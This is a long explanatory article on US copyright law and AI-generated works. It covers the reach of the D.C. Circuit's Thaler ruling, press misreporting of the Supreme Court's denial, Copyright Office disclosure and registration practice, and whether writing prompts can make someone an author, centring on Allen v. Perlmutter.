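The precedent in Thaler's case is the appeals court's decision of March 2025. Its force depends on who is applying it.

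| Who | Effect of the D.C. Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|
| The federal district court in Washington, D.C. | Must follow it |
| Later three-judge panels of the D.C. Circuit | Must follow it unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule |
| The Copyright Office | Can rely on it when refusing applications from anywhere in the country |
| Federal courts elsewhere | May find it persuasive, but can disagree |
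| The Supreme Court | Can reach its own answer in a later case |

Even in Washington, the ruling binds judges only on the points the panel needed to decide. *Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?*, by Greenberg and Ganir (2026), two lawyers at Dorsey & Whitney, lists four principles that the denial "left intact". The first is that a work an AI system generates autonomously, without meaningful human contribution, lacks the authorship that copyright requires. The others are that people can still claim works they make with AI's help, that each such claim depends on its facts, and that the applicant's description of the AI's role matters. The panel needed only the first to rule against Thaler. A judge may use the others as guidance in an artist's case, but they don't determine how much the artist must have contributed.

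The law firm Knobbe Martens gave the denial much more weight, writing that it "essentially applies this principle nationwide". That is legally wrong, because refusing to review a regional court's decision doesn't extend it to other regions. In practice the firm has a point, since the Copyright Office handles registration for the whole country and requires a human author for every work. But the Office already did that before Thaler sued, so the denial didn't change where the requirement applies.

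Knobbe Martens also expected any change to require action by Congress. But another appeals court could still disagree with the D.C. Circuit, which would give the Supreme Court a stronger reason to hear a case on the issue.

Other lawyers were more careful. The firm Faegre Drinker wrote in *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) that it "appears settled" that AI cannot be an author. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) called the question "largely resolved". The denial adds no support for either description, but both are fair, mainly because no appeals court has ruled the other way and the Seventh Circuit, in its case about a garden, also said that authors must be human.

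No court appears to have followed, limited or departed from the D.C. Circuit's ruling since March 2026. The two suits most likely to test it are outside Washington, since people can usually sue a federal agency where they live:

- *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the Colorado case about the prize-winning picture, had reached the point where both sides had finished their written arguments and were waiting for a decision, according to IP & Media Law Updates. An appeal would go to the Tenth Circuit.
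- *Suryast v. Perlmutter* began in a federal court in California on May 8, 2026. It concerns a sunset photograph that Ankit Sahni, an Indian lawyer, had AI software restyle after Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. An appeal would go to the Ninth Circuit.

Both suits were still pending in early July, when the education site Copyrightlaws.com published *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026), and no later ruling in either has been found.

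A judge could rule for Jason Allen, who made the Colorado picture, or for Sahni without disagreeing with the D.C. Circuit that authors must be human, because both men say that they are the authors. The court might limit the Thaler decision to works for which nobody claims to be the human author, or it might say little about authorship. IP & Media Law Updates pointed out that a victory for either man might only require the Copyright Office to examine his work more closely. For a court to reject the Thaler ruling outright, someone would probably have to argue again that a machine can be an author, and few people have reason to.

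### "Declines", "lets stand" and "confirms"

In his 1950 opinion, Frankfurter also wrote that a democratic society relies on journalists to report what its judges do. The reports discussed here illustrate the range of wording readers saw, but they are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common each mistake was.

The clearest reports accurately said that the Court had refused to hear the case. Reuters wrote that it "declines to hear" the dispute, and the Malaysian newspaper *The Star* ran the story under the same headline. In the photography press, PetaPixel published *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026), and Schonauer's *State of the Art* (2026), in Pro Photo Daily, reported that the Court "will not hear" the case. The legal news service Mealey's published *Supreme Court Denies Petition In AI Art Copyright Case* (2026). Schneider's *The Final Word?*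 (2026), on the blog of the law firm Holland & Knight, said that the Court had "declined to weigh in" and that Thaler's efforts were over "at least for now".

Some of these reports got other details wrong. The lawyers warned in the petition that a later ruling would come too late, but PetaPixel presented this warning as their response to the denial. Schneider's headline described the case as one about "AI Authorship and Inventorship", but the petition raised only authorship. Both Schneider and Blake Brittain, who wrote the Reuters story, named DABUS as the system that made the picture, instead of the Creativity Machine.

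Other wording was defensible but easy to misread. *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) uses a phrase that American lawyers often use for a denial. The ruling does stand, but a reader could take "lets" to mean approval. The summary shown with the article in search results makes that mistake by describing the Copyright Office and the Supreme Court as together "affirm[ing]" that only human-created content qualifies. Courts affirm a decision after reviewing it, as the D.C. Circuit did with Howell's, but the Supreme Court declined to review the case.

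IPWatchdog's headline, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026), could suggest that the justices had considered whether to register the picture. The article is accurate, and reports that they "declined invitations from both sides" to clarify the law. Futurism's *Slop Protection* described "a recent Supreme Court decision" as a major obstacle to copyright in AI art. Most readers would take that phrase to mean a ruling, although a refusal to hear a case is also a kind of decision.

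Techdirt's *Stephen Thaler's Legendary AI Copyright Losing Streak Ends* was right that Thaler has "nowhere left to appeal" in this case, and it limited its conclusion to works with no human creative input. It also joked that his picture is now "officially in the public domain", meaning anyone can use it. That follows from the D.C. Circuit's reading of American law, not from the Supreme Court's denial. The D.C. Circuit's ruling has no force in other countries.

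Some writers attributed reasoning to the Supreme Court, which gave none when it refused to hear the case. The German advertising magazine W&V labeled its column *Warum KI niemals träumt* (2026), or "Why AI never dreams", with the words "US Supreme Court Urteil" ("US Supreme Court judgment"). The columnist, Max Anzile, who runs a group of digital agencies, wrote that the judges' reasoning was brief and unmistakable: without a human creator, there is no copyright. That is a fair summary of the D.C. Circuit's conclusion.

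In June, the websites of at least two Montana newspapers, the *Ravalli Republic* (Webber, 2026) and the *Montana Standard*, carried a sponsored article about what the denial meant for marketers, headlined *The Supreme Court Just Confirmed AI Images Can't Be Owned*. The description supplied with the article is more accurate than the headline because it states that the Court "declined to hear" the case.

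Some legal publications also read too much into the denial. *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal*, a post on a Syracuse University law journal's website, interpreted the refusal as "more of a reaffirmation" that intellectual property law protects human creativity. *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, called it "a final nail in the coffin". That is a reasonable comment on Thaler's own application, but not on the legal question.

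In *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, Bomboy (2026), the editor in chief of the National Constitution Center, correctly reported that the Court had denied the appeal "without comment", but ended by incorrectly writing that it "agreed with" the appeals court and with Solicitor General John Sauer, who represented the government. The Court denied the petition, as Sauer wanted, but that doesn't mean it agreed with him or the appeals court about who can be an author.

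One likely cause of such slips is that reporters have to explain why Thaler lost, and only the lower courts gave reasons. Reporters can easily attribute those reasons to the Supreme Court, the court named in the headline.

### Made by AI or made with AI

The other common mistake is to overstate which works the case covered. Thaler's application described a picture that a machine had made autonomously, but "AI-generated" can also describe a picture that a person planned, prompted and partly repainted. Webber's headline covers "AI Images" in general, although the description with the article narrows this to "purely AI-generated images". The headline of PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* is also much broader than the ruling, but the article explains that people can modify such images by hand and get protection, and that the Copyright Office has registered at least one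 AI-generated image because it had enough human authorship.

Using the label can even prejudge a case. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from May 2026* (2026), the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, called Sahni's picture an "AI-Generated Image". According to Copyrightlaws.com, Sahni says AI merely enhanced his picture. The court in California may have to decide which description is more accurate.

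Brittain's story for Reuters distinguished Thaler from artists who say they used Midjourney as an aid. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* used the word "ruling", but it explained that people who use AI as a creative tool had no answer yet. Mayer Brown described the denial more precisely, writing that it left the D.C. Circuit's opinion "standing, and unaddressed by the Supreme Court".

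Mayer Brown also made the only known correction, which concerned whether Thaler had prompted his system. Its description of the denial's legal effect was already accurate and did not change.

Either mistake could mislead an artist. Suppose an illustrator generates a picture of a fox with AI, repaints much of it by hand and puts it in a children's book she wrote. If she believes that nobody can own an image made with AI, she may not bother to register the book or object when a company copies the fox. Yet copyright protects her text and probably much of what she painted. By the time she learns this, it may be too late to seek statutory damages from that company.

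Now suppose she writes a program that produces pictures without any instructions, and the Copyright Office refuses to register one of them. A federal judge in California could disagree with the D.C. Circuit and side with her, but if she believes the Supreme Court has ruled on the question, she will assume no lower court could help her. This mistake would probably hurt her less than the one about the fox, because the judge would be more likely to agree with the D.C. Circuit.

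## How does the Copyright Office register works that contain AI-generated material?

Thaler claimed that the machine worked alone, but most people who use AI to make a book, film or picture want to register it as partly their own work. The Copyright Office allows this if a person contributed enough creative material. The registration covers only that person's contribution, and the applicant has to exclude the rest from the claim.

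The rules come from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), a policy statement that took effect on March 16, 2023. Their legal basis is section 409 of the Copyright Act, which lets the Register ask applicants for information that bears on whether a copyright exists, who owns it or how long it lasts. Two officials in charge of registration policy, Robert Kasunic and Erik Bertin, explained the rules in a webinar that June. The transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), is more useful than the guidance to someone filling in the form because it covers more than a dozen invented examples.

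### What applicants must disclose

Applicants must disclose and exclude AI-generated content that is "more than de minimis", or more than trivial. To test for this, Kasunic suggested asking whether the AI's contribution would qualify for copyright if a person had made it. He declined to set a minimum number of words, pixels or musical notes.

| Use of AI | Disclose it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for plot ideas, names and sample dialogue, then writes the book herself | No | The book contains none of the AI's text |
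| A publisher has AI check a textbook's spelling and generate its table of contents | No | A person who did this would earn no copyright for it |
| Television producers use AI to blur faces and license plates | No | The same reason |
| A children's author gets stuck and has AI write two rhyming lines, six or seven times | Yes | A person who wrote those lines could have copyright in them |
| A film director uses AI to recreate the New York skyline | Yes | The same reason |

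Copyright law requires so little creativity that even a dozen lines of verse exceed the threshold. But the duty to disclose covers what ends up in the work, not which tools the author used. IPWatchdog's *Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter Jumps into the Great AI Debate* (2024) said the policy also requires applicants to disclose their use of AI tools. That overstates the requirement, since the novelist in the first example used AI throughout her planning and has nothing to disclose.

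Bertin said that none of this was really new. Applicants already had to exclude material that was previously published, previously registered, in the public domain or owned by someone else. The Office treats AI-generated material as a fifth category and accepts an equally brief description of it, such as "some text generated by AI", and does not want a detailed list of every use.

Bishop, the law professor who filed a brief in Thaler's case, objected to special registration burdens on people who create with generative software. These applicants do face a light burden, since they must use the Standard Application. The Office's other forms have no field for excluding material.

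Some authors can avoid disclosure by registering their own work before adding AI-generated material. Kasunic gave the example of a writer who finishes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it into English. The Office would probably refuse to register the translation, which no human wrote. But anyone who copies the translation also copies the Spanish book, so the writer can register the Spanish version and sue on that basis.

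### What happens if an applicant conceals AI use

The Office usually accepts the statements in an application as true, so it may never notice an omission. If it finds one, it can cancel the registration or add a note to the record clarifying what the registration covers.

The more serious risk comes later, in an infringement suit, where a court may disregard a registration under section 411(b) of the Act if the applicant knowingly gave the Office inaccurate information and the truth would have led to a refusal. Since owners usually need a registration to sue, this could end the case. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court required that the applicant knew of the inaccuracy or was willfully blind to it, so an honest mistake is not enough.

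The condition about refusal may protect some applicants who concealed their use of AI. Suppose a novelist hides the fact that AI wrote one chapter out of thirty. She could argue that the Office would have registered the other twenty-nine if it had known. The Office could reply that it refuses claims when the applicant won't exclude the AI-generated part, as it did with Jason Allen's prize-winning picture. Even if she won, she would not gain copyright in the AI-written chapter. Kasunic said that the presumption of validity that usually comes with a valid certificate does not extend to AI-generated material.

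To correct an omission while an application is pending, applicants can contact the Office's Public Information Office, whose staff will add a note for the examiner. After registration, they can file a supplementary registration, which adds the disclaimer but leaves the original entry and its date on the record. A court can then decide which registration date applies, and that may determine whether the owner can seek statutory damages. Kasunic said the Office was not generally reopening registrations from before March 16, 2023, and that a failure to disclose before that date was unlikely to count as a knowing inaccuracy.

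### Three ways to protect part of a work

*Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), known as the Part 2 report, is the U.S. Copyright Office's fullest account of what a person can protect in a work that contains AI-generated material. About half of the more than 10,000 public comments the Office had received dealt with this subject. Most of those commenters agreed that material generated wholly by AI cannot have copyright, but they disagreed about works to which a person had contributed something.

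The report concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to make that user the author of the output. It recognized three kinds of human contribution that copyright can protect: a person's own work that remains visible in the output, a creative selection or arrangement of material, and creative changes to what the AI produced. An examiner has to assess each work individually.

*Rose Enigma*, by the artist Kris Kashtanova, is the clearest example of the first kind. Kashtanova drew a picture by hand and had an AI system render it as a finished image. The Office registered the work in March 2023. According to *AI Copyright Is Three Problems and Your Contract Covers One* (Brinsa, 2026), the registration covers the parts of the drawing that survived in the image, such as the outline of a mask and the arrangement of rosebuds. Kashtanova disclaimed the lighting and shadows, which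 the AI had added.

Ankit Sahni, who is suing in California over his restyled sunset photograph, also started from his own work, but the Copyright Office refused to register the result. His 2021 application for *SURYAST* named both him and RAGHAV, an AI painting app, as authors (Brown and Hummel, 2023, *Copyright Office Affirms Refusal of AI Authorship*). In December 2023, the Review Board upheld the refusal because the app was "responsible for determining how to interpolate", or combine, the photograph and van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

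The results differ mainly because the applicants claimed different things. Kashtanova claimed the parts of a drawing that remained visible, while Sahni claimed the restyled picture. The refusal did not affect any copyright in his photograph. If someone copied the restyled picture, Sahni might still be able to sue over whatever it kept from the photograph, much like the writer with the Spanish book.

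Kashtanova's earlier comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, shows what selection and arrangement can protect. The artist registered it in 2022 without mentioning that the image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures. The Office questioned the registration only after Kashtanova announced on social media that the AI artwork was registered. In February 2023 it canceled the registration and issued a narrower one, which covers the text and the artist's selection and arrangement of the words and pictures. The new registration does not cover the individual pictures, so in the Office's view copying one of them would not infringe the copyright, although reprinting the whole comic would.

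Copyright law protected arrangements of separate items long before AI. The editor of an anthology, for example, can have copyright in the selection and order of poems that other people wrote. The Copyright Office applied the same idea to the parts of a single picture when it registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese" in January 2025. Kent Keirsey, then the head of the AI-image company Invoke, generated an image and repeatedly marked areas of it for the software to fill in again, a technique called inpainting. The Office first refused the claim, but accepted it after Keirsey showed how he had assembled the picture. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated parts, but not the parts themselves.

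The Part 2 report, published at almost the same time, helps explain the decision. It distinguished prompts alone from tools that let a user choose and regenerate particular regions of an image, because those tools can give the user control over where individual elements go. Whether the result is creative enough for copyright still depends on the case.

For artists this registration matters more than *Zarya*, because it protects a picture in which every visible part came from an AI system. But the protection is narrow, so copying the whole composition would probably infringe the copyright but taking one detail would not. No court has tested the registration, and Keirsey's company had a commercial interest in showing that its customers could get one. The Copyright Alliance's *Creator Spotlight with Creative Technologist Kent Keirsey* (2026) suggests that even this trade group for copyright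 owners, which has often criticized AI companies, thinks his experience is worth sharing with other artists.

The third kind of contribution, changing the AI's output, depends on how much a person changes. Bertin considered a novel made up of messages between a man and an AI system. The author could register his revisions to the AI's messages but had to exclude the AI text he had left unchanged. Bertin said that sharpening a picture or turning its background from green to blue would normally be too small a change to protect, and in *Zarya* the Office found that Kashtanova's retouching of the heroine's mouth was too slight to count.

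The Office has published few other decisions on AI-assisted works. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (updated November 17, 2026) discusses only three besides Thaler's: *Zarya*, *SURYAST* and Allen's picture. All three date from 2023, and the paper mentions no Review Board decision on AI from 2025 or 2026. It calls all three denials of registration, but *Zarya* is still registered, with narrower coverage.

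### A picture book on the application form

Suppose a writer makes a picture book about a lighthouse. She writes the text and has an AI system generate sixteen illustrations, then prints them out and corrects six of them in paint. On four, she only removes small faults, such as an extra finger. On the other two, she paints in a flock of gulls and a stormy sky of her own design. She could fill in the Standard Application like this:

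| Part of the form | What she enters |
|---|---|
| Author | Her own name, without the AI system or the company behind it |
| Author Created | The box for text, plus a short note under "Other": "hand-painted additions to AI-generated artwork; arrangement of text and artwork" |
| Material Excluded | Under "Other": "artwork generated by artificial intelligence" |
| New Material Included | The box for text, plus the same short note as under "Author Created" |
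| Note to Copyright Office | Optional: a sentence saying which two pictures she repainted and how |
| Copy of the work | The complete book, including the AI-generated pictures |

She has to complete both "Material Excluded" and "New Material Included", or the online system will show an error message. If she isn't sure what to write, she can state that the book contains AI-generated material, and the Office will contact her.

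The registration should cover her text, the gulls, the sky and her arrangement of the book. It would not cover the ten pictures she did not change. It probably would not cover the four with small corrections either, since removing a finger is closer to Kashtanova's retouching than to painting a new sky.

The form would not record exactly where her painting begins. Bertin said that entries as general as "some AI generated artwork" and "some human created artwork" would usually be enough, because their purpose is to warn courts and the public that the work contains something the applicant can't claim. This makes registration easy but leaves the question of which parts she painted to any later lawsuit. If another publisher copies the stormy sky, she will have to prove she painted it, so she should keep the original printouts and photographs of her work in progress.

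She could also register the text alone before adding any pictures. That would give her what Kasunic called the "cleanest claim" and require no disclosure, but it wouldn't cover the painting or the arrangement.

### How many works, and what has changed since the denial

The Office's figures have risen quickly:

- In June 2023, Kasunic said the Office had received fewer than 100 claims for works known to contain AI-generated material.
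- In January 2025, it reported having registered "hundreds" of such works.
- On April 21, 2026, Perlmutter put the number of registrations at more than 6,000, according to Schliep (2026), in *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*.
- On May 12, 2026, she told a Senate subcommittee that it was more than 7,000, as recorded in Perlmutter (2026), *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*.

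The "hundreds" that the Department of Justice cited to the Supreme Court in January 2026 was probably the Office's figure from a year earlier.

Works with disclosed AI material are well under 1 percent of what the Office has registered since the guidance took effect. It made 415,780 registrations of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year alone, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Facts at a Glance*. The true share of works with AI material must be higher, because the count leaves out works whose applicants used AI without disclosing it. The increase could reflect more disclosure as well as more use of AI.

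The figures also don't show how often the Office refuses registration. Kasunic said in 2023 that disclosure led to a refusal "only occasionally", but the Office had seen fewer than 100 claims by then, and it has not published a refusal rate since.

The Office does not appear to have changed its practice between the Supreme Court's denial and mid-November. The Congressional Research Service still presented the 2023 guidance and the Part 2 report as the Office's current position. In September, the Office's website still linked to the third edition of the Compendium. The procedure for disclaiming AI material also appears unchanged.

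In a footnote to her May testimony, Perlmutter wrote that the Office planned to say more about disclaimers "later this year," including information to supplement the 2023 guidance. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026* (2026) reported that the Office had also proposed changes that would affect applicants in general, including much higher registration fees and the elimination of one type of application. Higher fees would make it more expensive to register a text first and the illustrated book later.

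### Do disclaimers amount to a ban?

Abbott complained to the Supreme Court that applicants must disclaim whatever the AI produced, and that complaint can also apply to AI-assisted works. If the Office excludes every AI-generated part, 7,000 registrations show only that it protects human work, which nobody disputed. An artist who spent weeks directing an image generator would then be no better off than one who typed a single word.

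The Copyright Office looks at human control over a work's expression, not at whether the work contains AI output. In its brief to the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice quoted the test from the Office's guidance, "the extent to which the human had creative control over the work's expression". Under this test, a finding that the machine determined the expression leads to a disclaimer. The guidance also states that using an AI tool sometimes raises no question about authorship, and that the applicant then has nothing to disclaim.

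The Office is right that its rule is not a ban in principle, and the registration of Keirsey's picture supports this. But the guidance comes close to a ban for the most common way of using AI. The Office assumes that when a system receives "solely a prompt", the technology determines the expression, and it treats follow-up prompts the same way. An examiner who applies that assumption has little left to decide about how much control a particular artist had. The Office based the assumption on its understanding of the systems available in 2023 and repeated it in 2025 for the technology of that time, so it could become outdated as the tools improve.

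The application form asks applicants to exclude material "generated by artificial intelligence". Under the Office's own test, identifying that material depends on who controlled the expression as well as which software was used, so applicants have to make a legal judgment before the Office does. A cautious artist may therefore exclude more than the law requires.

Excluding AI-generated pictures from the claim could be costly if a court later decides that the artist's level of control was enough for copyright. The artist would probably have to register the pictures before suing over them, and by then it might be too late to seek statutory damages for earlier copying. But an artist who claims everything risks getting no registration. In Allen's case, the Office argued in January 2026 that works like his do not qualify unless the applicant clearly limits the claim to their own contributions,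 according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* (2026).

Someone in the webinar asked why the Office didn't wait for the courts to settle such questions. Kasunic answered that it "can't afford to wait", because applications keep arriving and examiners have to decide them. He added that judges are free to disagree with the Office, and the Colorado court can do so if it finds that Allen's prompts gave him enough control over his picture.

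## Can a person become an author by writing prompts?

The courts did not decide this question in Thaler's case because he had not told the Copyright Office that any instructions from him shaped the picture. The Office's position is that prompts alone do not make anyone an author, and no court has yet decided whether that is right. The first ruling may come in a suit by Jason Allen, who entered prompts at least 624 times to make a prize-winning picture and could not register it.

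A long, inventive prompt can itself be copyrightable, but that doesn't settle who is the author of the picture the system returns. Copyright covers expression, not ideas, so the person who wrote the prompt is the picture's author only if they determined at least some of its expression. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote in its announcement *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright protects AI output "only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements".

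### Why the Office thinks prompts are not enough

In the Part 2 report, the U.S. Copyright Office compared the user of an AI system to a client who hires an artist. American courts have repeatedly held that clients do not become authors by explaining what they want. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman had told a team of programmers what a program should do and how it should sort data. She wrote none of the code, and the court held that she was not one of its authors. A client can be an author, but only if the other party merely carries out the instructions. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), a man had collected maps and given a printing firm detailed instructions for combining them. The court thought he could be the author because the printer did only "rote or mechanical transcription".

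The Office thinks an image generator is much more like the programmers than the printer. To show this, the Office asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe over the Sunday paper in stormy weather. The prompt also contained terms about lighting, focus and framing. The picture included the glasses and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini filled in everything the prompt left out, such as the cat's breed, coloring, pose and expression. It also added an unrequested human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office entered the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

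According to the Copyright Office, revising a prompt doesn't make the user an author, because it produces more pictures to choose from without giving the user more control over how the system makes them. The hours spent don't count either, since the Supreme Court held in *Feist*, the telephone directory case, that copyright rewards originality and not hard work.

Some commenters told the Copyright Office that a user becomes the author of a picture by recognizing it as the right result and accepting it. They could cite *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the court suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could adopt the resulting change as his own. The Office answered that choosing one picture from a set the user did not control is not the kind of creative act that copyright protects.

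Several scholars had defended this position before the Office adopted it. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, imagined going to a gallery of African paintings to look for one of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance. He wrote that finding one "in no way makes me an author". Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo argued in 2019 that if people could become authors by adopting finished works they had no part in making, copyright would in effect give them rights in ideas. The 1951 case was different because the engraver had made the engraving.

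The Office limited its conclusion to "current generally available technology". It accepted that AI systems might give users so much control that the system's contribution became rote or mechanical, and that prompts could then be enough for authorship. But some systems already rewrite a user's prompt before generating anything, and the Office thought improvements in this automatic rewriting might reduce users' control.

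The commission cases are a reasonable starting point but an imperfect fit. In *Payday*, the court had to decide whether a client should share credit with people who were undoubtedly authors. Judges may be stricter about admitting a second author than about recognizing the only person who could be one. The Office also wrote that a client can "oversee, direct, and understand" a human artist's contributions, unlike those of an AI system. The law firm Perkins Coie objected that the Office had not clearly explained why a user who can show enough influence over the final result isn't also overseeing and directing the process. "Rote or mechanical" is a very demanding standard. The Office itself remarked in a footnote that a system that followed instructions so closely would raise questions about how useful AI was for creative expression.

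The cat prompt is also easy to criticize because it leaves out details, such as the breed, that its writer could have specified. Those gaps don't prove that a better prompt would leave as many. The missing wood and the stray hand are stronger evidence, because they show that the system left out something the prompt asked for and added something that makes no sense in the scene.

### The case for prompters

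Hardly anyone argues that writing a prompt of a few words makes a person an author. Edward Lee, a law professor, told the Copyright Office in 2023 that a prompt of one or two words was unlikely to qualify. The disagreement is about detailed prompts and long series of revisions.

Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a person who gives an AI system enough detail should be the author if the output reflects "that person's original conception of the work". This wording resembles the Supreme Court's in *Sarony*, the 1884 case about the photograph of Oscar Wilde. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major film studios, thought a rule that prompts can never be enough would overlook the possibility that prompts could become detailed enough to supply the substance of the output.

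Their argument is strongest when the prompt itself contains expression. Suppose a novelist gives an image generator a page from her own book that describes a ferry captain's scarred hands, patched yellow coat and cabin full of stopped clocks. The passage is her copyrighted text, so it would be odd to call everything in it a mere idea once she uses it as a prompt. If the picture shows that captain in that cabin, some of what makes it distinctive came from her.

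Even Gervais allowed for exceptional cases in which a detailed prompt contains creative choices that anyone can perceive directly in the output. The Office already takes a similar approach to drawings, as when it registered the parts of Kris Kashtanova's sketch that remained visible in *Rose Enigma*. The same approach to text would give the novelist rights in the details that came from her passage, but not in the brushwork or the light. The Office has not explained in general terms why a perceptible drawing can count and a perceptible description cannot. It has a practical reason to treat them differently, because a drawing fixes the shape of a leaf, whereas words such as "patched yellow coat" fit any number of coats.

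For the same reason, the rule that copyright requires only slight creativity helps prompters less than they hope. The dispute is over whose creativity an AI image shows, not how much.

The argument that repeated prompting makes someone an author is harder to assess. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association compared a person who keeps prompting until the picture matches their vision to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared the same person to someone spinning a roulette wheel. Which comparison fits depends on whether the system builds on its last picture, as a painter builds on earlier dabs, or starts again each time, as a roulette wheel does with each spin.

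### How far is a prompt like a camera?

Photography is the preferred precedent of people who claim authorship through prompting, because a photographer also presses a button and lets a machine make the picture. The comparison fits some parts of the process better than others.

| Part of the process | With a camera | With text prompts alone | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging the scene | Sarony posed Wilde and arranged the clothes and light, but a street photographer arranges nothing | The user describes a scene, and the system decides how to fill it | Partly, since the law doesn't require a photographer to arrange anything |
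| Viewpoint | The photographer decides where to stand and what to leave out | The user can ask for a close-up, but the system sets the exact framing | Weakly |
| Timing | The photographer chooses the moment | Nothing happens in front of the machine, so there is no moment to catch | No |
| The machine's part | The camera records light from things in front of it | The system produces shapes and colors from patterns in its training data and random noise | No |
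| Chance | A bird may fly into the frame | The system fills in whatever the user didn't specify | Yes, but the system usually leaves much more to chance |
| Choosing the result | The photographer may keep one picture out of hundreds | The user may keep one picture out of hundreds | Partly, since the photographer also took the other pictures |

The fourth row shows the most important difference. A camera adds very little of its own, so what is distinctive about a photograph comes from the photographer or the world, whereas an image generator adds a great deal that comes from neither the prompt writer nor the world.

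Copyright depends on whether a person's choices shaped the expression, so a small choice that shaped it can count for more than a great deal of thought that had no such effect. Prompters can point out that photographers get copyright easily. A tourist who photographs a cathedral with a phone makes hardly any of the choices that Sarony made, since the phone sets the focus and exposure, yet the tourist usually gets a copyright. Someone who spends a week refining a description has surely thought harder about the picture. But the tourist chose where to stand and when to press the button, and those choices determined what the picture shows.

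A photographer's copyright can also be narrow. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), a federal appeals court considered a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback and found that the photographer's copyright did not cover many elements of it, including the pose. If courts treated prompters like photographers, prompters would likely own only what their instructions determined, which for a short prompt might be nothing.

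Jackson Pollock was the author of his paintings even though he dripped and flung paint without knowing exactly where each drop would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colors, built up the layers, decided where to add paint and used his own body to apply it. In its view, authorship depends on "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome". It compared selecting an AI image to curating a living garden, referring to the wildflower case in which the Seventh Circuit had refused copyright.

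This is a good answer to the claim that chance is harmless. It's less convincing as a reason to reject all prompting, because control comes in degrees. The Kernochan Center, a copyright institute at Columbia University that largely sided with the Office, said an author must be able to "constrain or channel" what the program does. A detailed prompt does that to some extent. How much is a factual question about the particular system, and the comparison with Pollock's drip painting doesn't resolve it.

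### Allen v. Perlmutter

In August 2022, Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* (roughly, "Space Opera Theater") won the $300 first prize for digital art by emerging artists at the Colorado State Fair. Other artists directed a good deal of abuse at him on social media. He had told the fair that he used Midjourney. The two judges later said they hadn't known Midjourney was an AI system, but would have given him the prize anyway.

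Allen applied to register the picture on September 21, 2022, naming himself as sole author. The application did not mention AI, and the Office's guidance did not expressly require applicants to disclose its use until the following March. But the prize had made national news, so the examiner knew Allen had used Midjourney and asked for the exact prompts.

Allen refused to disclose his prompts, saying that revealing them might be like "explaining a magic trick". He gave only a general description, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's main brief in his case. The prompts covered the subject, type of scene, tone, use of color, composition, how lifelike the image should be, and the style or era.

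He did explain his method. Each time he entered a prompt, Midjourney returned a grid of four images, so 624 attempts would have produced about 2,500. He picked one and used the "variations" feature to get four more with a similar style and composition, then chose one of those. He enlarged it, corrected flaws and adjusted details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

The examiner agreed that the finished work showed "new creative authorship" by Allen and was willing to consider registering only that contribution, but Allen wanted to register the whole picture. The Office refused in December 2022 and again in June 2023. The Review Board issued the final refusal on September 5, 2023, finding that the Midjourney image remained in substantial form in the finished work and that Allen's only contribution to that image was the text he typed. Because he would not disclaim the image,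 the Board refused to register any part of the work.

Allen sued in the federal district court in Colorado on September 26, 2024. By April 2025 he had hired the lawyer who was representing Thaler, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Allen needs quite a different argument from Thaler's because he claims to be the author himself, whereas Thaler credited a machine. In August 2025, Allen asked Judge William J. Martínez to rule for him without a trial. Law360 reported that his motion likened using AI to using a camera. Lee filed a brief supporting him on September 3, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* page.

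Allen's lawyers argued that he had selected the scene, its elements and its tone, and had refined them more than 600 times. They pointed out that copyright requires little originality and that the picture had won an art competition. They also argued that "[a]ccidental, luck-based creation has a long history of protectability". To show that authors don't have to do the physical work themselves, they cited a law professor's finding that Sarony relied on assistants to stage his scenes and operate the camera.

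The government answered on January 16, 2026, and asked the judge to rule in its favor instead. It agreed that an author may use machines and need not physically make the work, and said that nobody had called the picture unoriginal. But it argued that Allen had not originated the part that Midjourney produced. It compared him to a collector who gives an artist general directions and turns down several attempts before accepting one.

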